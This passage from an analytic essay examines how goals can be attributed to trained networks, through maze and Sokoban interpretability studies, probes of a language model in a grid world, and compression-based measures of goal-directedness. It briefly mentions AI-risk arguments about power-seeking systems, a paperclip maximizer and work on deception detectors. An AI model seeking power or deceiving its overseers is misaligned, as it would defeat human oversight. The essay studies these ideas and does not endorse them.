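Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that context determines which it pursues. Cheese attracted the mouse more when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in regions of other sizes. Their conclusion fits Belrose and Pope's picture of context-dependent rules, but the network also has identifiable parts that track something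 it pursues.

It is less clear that those parts represent a goal. Editing a cheese channel might give the mouse a new destination, or it might make the mouse act as if it saw cheese where there is none. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese-related activity often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which supports the second interpretation. The channels would then represent something more like a belief about where the cheese is, and the tendency to approach it would come from the layers that use this information.

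### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had learned the game without an explicit model of how moves change the board. The network runs its layers three times before each move, which gives it extra time to compute.

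Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to predict whether a box would later leave a given square and in which direction. Taken together over all the squares on the board, the predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a path that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the paths predicted its actions more accurately.

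To test whether the network uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the start of the long route as part of the plan. Edits to the final layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along it in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

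This is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, since it consists largely of examples in which the network changed a bad plan. They also say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

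In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the individual channels and weights of a network with the same design. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as *path channels*, which store future moves. When they erased what these channels carried over from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

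The weights between path channels extend each path a short distance at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The team used their understanding of this mechanism to improve the network by hand. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

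They found the same mechanisms in four more networks, each trained from a different seed. An attributor could use this result to estimate training's bias toward particular algorithms. All five networks plan in this way, so adding one imaginary run that does and one that doesn't gives a probability of 6/7, or 86%, that the next one will. The estimate applies only to this training recipe and this game. The game has few shortcuts, so it is the kind of environment where Vendrov thought search might appear.

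Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. They make a strong case for the planning process, but the goal is harder to locate. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, so shorter solutions earned more reward. Yet the values in the path channels don't reflect path length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because paths grow at a limited speed, and the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. The team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone inferring the network's goal who looked only for a stored preference for short routes would have missed why it tends to choose them.

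The main goal raises a similar question. Some channels record where the targets are, but the network pushes boxes *onto* targets because certain weights start paths there. An attributor could call the target channels the goal and the rest of the network the planner, or call those channels beliefs about the board and place the goal in the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their account is the most detailed of any network this complex, so more detail of the same kind may not settle which description is right.

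### A language model in a grid world

Researchers understand much less about goals inside language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites studies in which language models select later outputs before producing the text that leads up to them. One of these studies, Lindsey et al. (2025), traced many mechanisms inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that each of the study's explanations is valid only for the prompt studied.

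The grid-world study used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The team gave the model a grid as text and asked it to reach a goal square. They trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity just before the model began to reason. The best probe identified up to 75.7% of squares correctly. Even in 15 × 15 grids, it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average.

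This rough map helped explain some of the model's errors. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal in the decoded one. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good. Over all moves, the real grid matched the model's choices better, with about 87% optimal in it and 82.5% in the decoded grid.

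A separate probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. The best accuracy for predicting five moves in a row was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about later moves, but far less than the Sokoban network's path channels do.

The team also tried to change the model's moves by inserting activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at positions like those the probes had read did not work. The moves changed only when the team altered every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it outputs a move. Altering every layer where the model processes the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so that result is little evidence of a separate goal component. The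 team calls these patching experiments preliminary and says the causal link has not yet been established.

The prompt had also told the model where the goal was, so finding that position in the model's activity may show only that the model had processed the prompt, not that training had given it a goal. The team found a better candidate for a trained goal when it put a useless key on the grid. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The team suspects that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. But it used the probes only on grids without keys, so the probe results can't show whether the model internally represents keys as something to pursue.

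## What goal descriptions add once the function is known

Someone who knew what GPT-OSS-20B does in every possible grid could look up whether it would pick up a useless key. Adding that the model "wants keys" wouldn't improve the prediction. Goal descriptions would then need some other justification, and someone who can't find one might do better to drop them.

### Forecasting behaviour without goals

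Rohin Shah, whose noughts-and-crosses example introduced the predictive criterion, recommended something close to this in 2023. He was responding to arguments about AI risk in which the premise that a future system will have an objective leads to the conclusion that it will, for instance, seek power. Shah wanted the notion of "objective" in such arguments to be *probable*, meaning that we have good reason to expect systems trained by deep learning to have objectives in this sense. He also wanted it to be *predictive*, meaning that knowing a system's objective lets us forecast what it will do in new situations. He considered several notions and found that none met both criteria.

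| What "objective" refers to | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No, because agents may stop pursuing it in new situations |
| The measure that guides an explicit search inside the network | Not shown | Yes |
| Any utility function that the behaviour maximizes in every situation | Yes | No, because one can be made to fit any behaviour |
| A simple utility function that the behaviour maximizes in every situation | Not shown | Yes |
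| A utility function that explains the behaviour in training | Yes | No, because many such functions fit |

A notion that passed both tests would let us predict how future networks will generalize, and Shah thinks nobody understands deep learning well enough to do that. He doubts that knowing about simplicity bias is enough, because a network that knows a lot about the world and is fine-tuned to solve mazes could end up with any of several procedures that all seem simple. He does think simplicity supports some forecasts, such as that a language model with good spelling will keep spelling well. He also leaves open that someone might find a looser notion of internal search than the one in the table, and that this notion might pass both tests.

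Shah therefore prefers to forecast behaviour directly, stating what a system did in training, what it will do in a new situation, and why. A forecast for the invented CoinRun recipe might be: "In training, the agents ran to the right-hand end. With the coin in the middle, the next agent will probably run past it, because 70% of earlier agents did." This forecast mentions no goal, and a matched prior provides everything in it.

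In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, we couldn't say that people have goals. That would be absurd, because thinking about people's motives often helps us predict what they will do. Humans also have large neural networks that learn many tasks in many environments, so the success of describing humans in terms of goals is some evidence that it will work for advanced AI.

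Shah answered that taking human goals too literally does lead to bad predictions. Someone who reasoned that each person has an objective, and must therefore seek power and try to get rid of everyone else, would be wrong about almost everyone. When we say that Alice is trying to advance her career, listeners understand that she cares about other things too. They know this from long experience of other people and introspection, and Shah pointed out that we have neither for AI systems. The commenter then asked about aliens who landed yesterday, or octopuses bred for intelligence for a century. Shah said he would avoid ascribing goals to them too, though people could build up experience with the octopuses, as they probably will with AI systems.

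Shah's advice is good while the function is unknown, because "it wants X" can conceal a guess about generalization, and his format makes that guess explicit. But part of the commenter's objection still applies when the function is known. A complete list of what Alice would do in every situation would be of little use to anyone, and "she wants a promotion" summarizes many of its entries in four words. Anyone attributing a goal still has to know when such a summary is better than a description of the mechanism.

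### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that we should reject an explanation in terms of wants and thoughts if a single rule covers the same behaviour without mentioning them. For example, a thermostat's switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule covers all the behaviour we might explain by saying that the thermostat "wants" the room to be near 68 degrees and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it, so Bennett concludes that the explanation in terms of wants is false.

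By his *unity condition*, a system genuinely has wants and thoughts only if

- some class of its behaviour falls under a single account, in which it does whatever it thinks will bring about a certain kind of goal;
- no single mechanical generalization covers the same class.

A mechanical generalization in this sense links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, though both may vary in a few respects, such as direction. If a chameleon's tongue shoots out whenever a fly is near, in a direction that depends in a simple way on the fly's position, the chameleon fails the condition. An animal that gets food by running, digging, climbing and keeping still, in response to many sights, sounds and smells, probably satisfies it. Those inputs have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a way to get food. An observer who knows what the animal wants can predict that it will go after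 a rabbit somehow, but couldn't predict this from a separate account of each movement.

The condition is a matter of degree. Bennett accepts talk of goals fully when thousands of mechanisms lie behind the pattern, and grudgingly when there are only a few. Donald Davidson took him to imply that an animal could lose its wants when a scientist discovered how it works. Bennett replies that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want to catch them. Bennett answers that such a creature satisfies the condition if many different kinds of clue set off its one movement. If only one kind of stimulus does so, he sees little intuitive support for saying that the creature wants anything.

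A trained network can meet this condition even though one set of weights produces everything it does, because millions of weights don't amount to a rule that links one kind of input to one kind of movement. The condition still casts doubt on whether some agents have goals. Bennett notes that whether inputs belong to one sensory kind depends on how they appear to the animal, not to the observer. For a maze agent that follows the green channel, a yellow gem and a green line are inputs of the same kind, so a simple rule about brightness may have to replace "wants yellow things". The Sokoban network is a better candidate for having a goal, because it pushes boxes along very different routes that have little in common except that they lead to targets.

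Bennett doesn't give a precise way to count mechanisms. Anyone can join a thousand rules with "or" and call the result one rule. Measuring description length avoids this problem, because the joined rule is about as long as the thousand rules it contains.

### Goals as compression

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing. The description may include exceptions. For example, one can describe a picture of black and white stripes by giving the width of the stripes and listing the few spots with the wrong colour. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour in this sense. He accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact that makes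 only one of them correct.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has developed a related idea into a formal definition. Let U be a utility function and ζ a prior over environments, which plays the part of the agent's beliefs. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if one can choose U and ζ so that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

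C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Here C measures complexity in bits, and ζ₀ is a universal prior that gives more weight to simple environments. The term D(ζ₀‖ζ), a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes beliefs that depart from ζ₀. In one version of the definition, C is Kolmogorov complexity. Another version also counts computing time and memory. It uses the logarithm of the time, so searching every n-bit string adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

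Suppose the shortest program that gets as much cheese as a certain mouse takes 5,000 bits, and the cheese goal and the mouse's beliefs about mazes together take 300 bits. The mouse then has a goal-directed intelligence, g, of 4,700 bits. If we instead use a utility function that rewards exactly the moves this mouse makes, the function has to contain the whole policy, so it is about as long as the policy and g is close to zero. An agent that always moves right also scores close to zero, because its policy is as short as any goal that might explain it. A mouse that plans and a mouse that has memorized the same moves get the same score, because the definition refers only to policies.

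Kosoy intended her approach to counter Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. She conjectured that if two goals give the same policy a high enough score, the best policy for one will do almost as well by the other. She later said her formal version was probably false but a different version might hold. A commenter objected that even a true version wouldn't show that only one utility function fits the agent's behaviour. Kosoy replied that the aim might be only to produce behaviour that serves the utility function, not to identify it. Her definition also builds in an assumption about the planner, because it counts a goal only when the agent does well by it, which excludes the anti-rational cheese-hater from the start.

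*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a simpler measure, which can be written as

telos = K(behaviour) + constant − [K(U) + specification cost].

The specification length is the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all those optimal for U. This prevents an attributor from using a utility function that is zero everywhere. Every behaviour is optimal for that function, so the specification length is nearly as large as the complexity of the agent's behaviour, and the margin disappears.

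By this measure, an AI that did everything it could to make paperclips would have a very large telos, since very complex behaviour would follow from a short goal. A pocket calculator would have almost none, because its "goal" of giving the right answers is as complex as its behaviour. The essay puts people in between. These are informed guesses, since no algorithm can compute the lengths exactly.

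### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the predictive criterion into a measure that a computer can calculate, at least for small environments. For an agent with policy π that chooses among n actions at each step, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) towards U is

MEG = max over β of the average under π of Σ [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)].

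The sum runs over the agent's decisions, each an action a in a state s. The policy π_β is a model of an agent that pursues U with reliability β, and is otherwise as random as possible. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random. The calculation begins with some value of β and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the model policy π_β.
2. Compare the average utility that the real agent gets with the average that the model gets.
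3. Increase β if the real agent gets more, and decrease it if the real agent gets less.

Once the two averages match, the model predicts the agent as well as it can.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is −0.50. The average for random guessing is −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away has the same MEG, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could distinguish the two by giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than random.

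When U is unknown, the calculation also searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4 × 10 grid where an agent crosses from one corner to another beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, and each time measured the goal-directedness of a policy that was optimal for the enlarged goal. Goal-directedness towards the true reward fell as the task got easier, since more policies would have done well at it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one its policy was optimal for.

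MEG depends heavily on which variables the attributor allows U to refer to. If U can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, for the same reason that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, and note that one could instead penalize complex utility functions. If the attributor leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on which situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

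A clumsy agent will score low on many tasks even if it tries hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by measuring a model's relevant abilities and comparing its performance with what those abilities would allow, on a scale where 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of them. Suppose a model stacks blocks to build a tower. If random play reaches 10 centimetres, full use of its abilities would reach 30, and the model reaches 25, it scores 0.75. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore still be fully goal-directed. This method measures how hard a model pursues a task it is given, whereas MEG concerns which goal best summarizes its behaviour.

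### A comparison in bits

MEG rewards a goal for its predictions but doesn't charge for the goal's length. The two-part code behind the earlier comparison of a colour rule with a shape rule charges for length as well as errors, so it can also compare a goal with a rule that mentions no goal. Sending a receiver a record of n decisions, each between two options, with a description that is wrong a fraction e of the time costs, in bits,

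description length + n × [e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e))].

In an invented example, a goal takes 50 bits to describe, the planner that turns it into decisions takes 500, and the two together are wrong 5% of the time. A competing rule takes 200 bits and is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, correcting them takes 0.286 bits per decision for the goal and planner, and 0.469 for the rule.

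| Description | Total for 1,000 decisions | Total for 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| List of every decision | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| Rule | 669 bits | 4,890 bits |
| Goal with a 500-bit planner | 836 bits | 3,410 bits |
| Goal with a 2,500-bit planner | 2,836 bits | 5,410 bits |

The rule gives the shorter total description for 1,000 decisions, but the goal with the smaller planner does for 10,000. The two totals are equal at about 1,920 decisions. If the planner takes 2,500 bits, the rule's total is still shorter at 10,000 decisions, and the goal's becomes shorter only after about 12,900. An attributor who compares only the goal's 50 bits with the rule's 200 would choose the goal every time.

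The number of bits needed to specify the planner depends partly on who is attributing the goal. People understand each other largely by imagining themselves in the other person's place, so they already have a planner that works fairly well for humans. If the receiver already has the planner, describing 1,000 decisions by a goal takes only 336 bits, half as many as describing them by the rule. One planner can also serve for many networks. Describing 1,000 decisions by each of 100 networks takes 66,900 bits with a separate rule for each network, but about 36,100 bits with 100 goals and one 2,500-bit planner, provided that the planner suits them all. This supports both sides in the exchange between Shah and the commenter. Goal descriptions of humans can be short because we already know the planner, which is no reason to expect them to be short for a new kind of system.

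The same calculation applies to the language model in the grid world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, so "it heads for the goal square" summarizes its behaviour in many layouts. About 97% of its moves were optimal in 7 × 7 grids, but only about 79% were in 15 × 15 grids. A forecast that every move will be optimal therefore needs about 0.18 bits of correction per move in the small grids and 0.75 in the large ones.

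The team also built grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Compared with treating the routes as equally likely, knowing this preference saves about 0.09 bits per run. If adding "and it likes keys" to the description takes ten bits, the savings offset the addition after about 113 runs.

These calculations don't affect what the network does, because training has already determined its function by the time anyone compares descriptions of it. The attributor then judges how well a goal summarizes that function in a language the attributor has chosen.

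### Interpretationism about language models

Some philosophers accept *interpretationism*, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that very simple creatures could have such attitudes on this view, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Interpretationism is more permissive than Bennett's condition, which excludes the thermostat even if describing what it wants explains something.

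*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an artificial agent that plans a Valentine's Day party through many conversations over a day. Without the goal of holding the party, little connects those conversations, and it is hard to explain why the party gradually took shape. In Bennett's terms, the conversations have no common feature except their relevance to the party.

Some people think a goal description should do more than summarize well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for those who think that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. Someone who only wants a good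 summary doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a description can save bits whether or not it refers to a mental state.

It is also harder to find a summary of a language model that holds across situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that ascribing beliefs to these models is often helpful in practice, but notes that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context. A model may also treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Changing the prompt to test for a goal may therefore change the model's beliefs or its role instead. If every prompt requires specifying new beliefs and a new role, the description soon loses its advantage over a list.

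### Does the choice of language matter?

Whoever describes a system's goal chooses the language, the variables and the set of decisions to summarize. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MEG shows how well a system fits a particular modelling framework, not a property of the system.

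One of their arguments concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that wants cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or merely to have it. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. Bit-counting gives a partial answer, because an extra condition must save more bits than it takes to state. But if the record contains no case where the condition makes a difference, it saves nothing, and bit-counting selects the shorter goal by default.

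They also tested whether a network's goal can be detected from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that very different weights can implement the same goal, but acknowledge that the result might depend on the classifier's biases. The result is weak evidence that the weights contain no information about the task, since running the network on a few examples would have identified it.

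One can accept that goal-directedness depends on the observer and still consider the choice of description harmless. Two people who know the network's function but summarize it differently still agree about what the network will do. Each can recover the same function by listing the exceptions to their summary. The constant in the invariance theorem also matters less as the record of behaviour grows. Choosing a description is then like choosing a map projection, where one may be more convenient for sailors and another for comparing the sizes of countries. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to a pragmatic view of this kind, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

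Choosing the goal that is easier to state is less clearly harmless when people use a summary without its exceptions, as they nearly always do. Two goals that each get 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong may disagree about as many as 1,000 of them. If those include the rare dangerous decisions, the choice could cause harm even though both goals save the same number of bits.

Attributors also rarely know the whole function. They choose a summary that fits the behaviour they have seen and apply it to new situations, so the language they use to describe goals acts as a prior over generalizations. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives the example of an observer who knows only Newtonian physics and watches an agent build quantum computers. The observer might conclude that the agent has a strong and peculiar preference for certain arrangements of matter. This could fit everything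 the agent has built so far, but it wouldn't help predict the next design, which might look completely different and do the same job. A default prior over goals in one set of concepts can therefore look very strange in another.

People also use goal descriptions to decide how to change a system. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* notes that we attribute mental states to other people partly to find out how to influence them. Someone who says a mouse wants cheese may expect a little more training to make it want water instead. That might work for the mouse that plans its routes, but the same training might change only the turns practised during it if the mouse has memorized every turn.

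So the choice of language is harmless if the attributor has the function and can check the summary against it, but the original problem returns if the attributor has only a sample of behaviour. Even knowing the complete function isn't enough to predict the effects of further training, since the two mice have the same shortest goal description but may respond differently.
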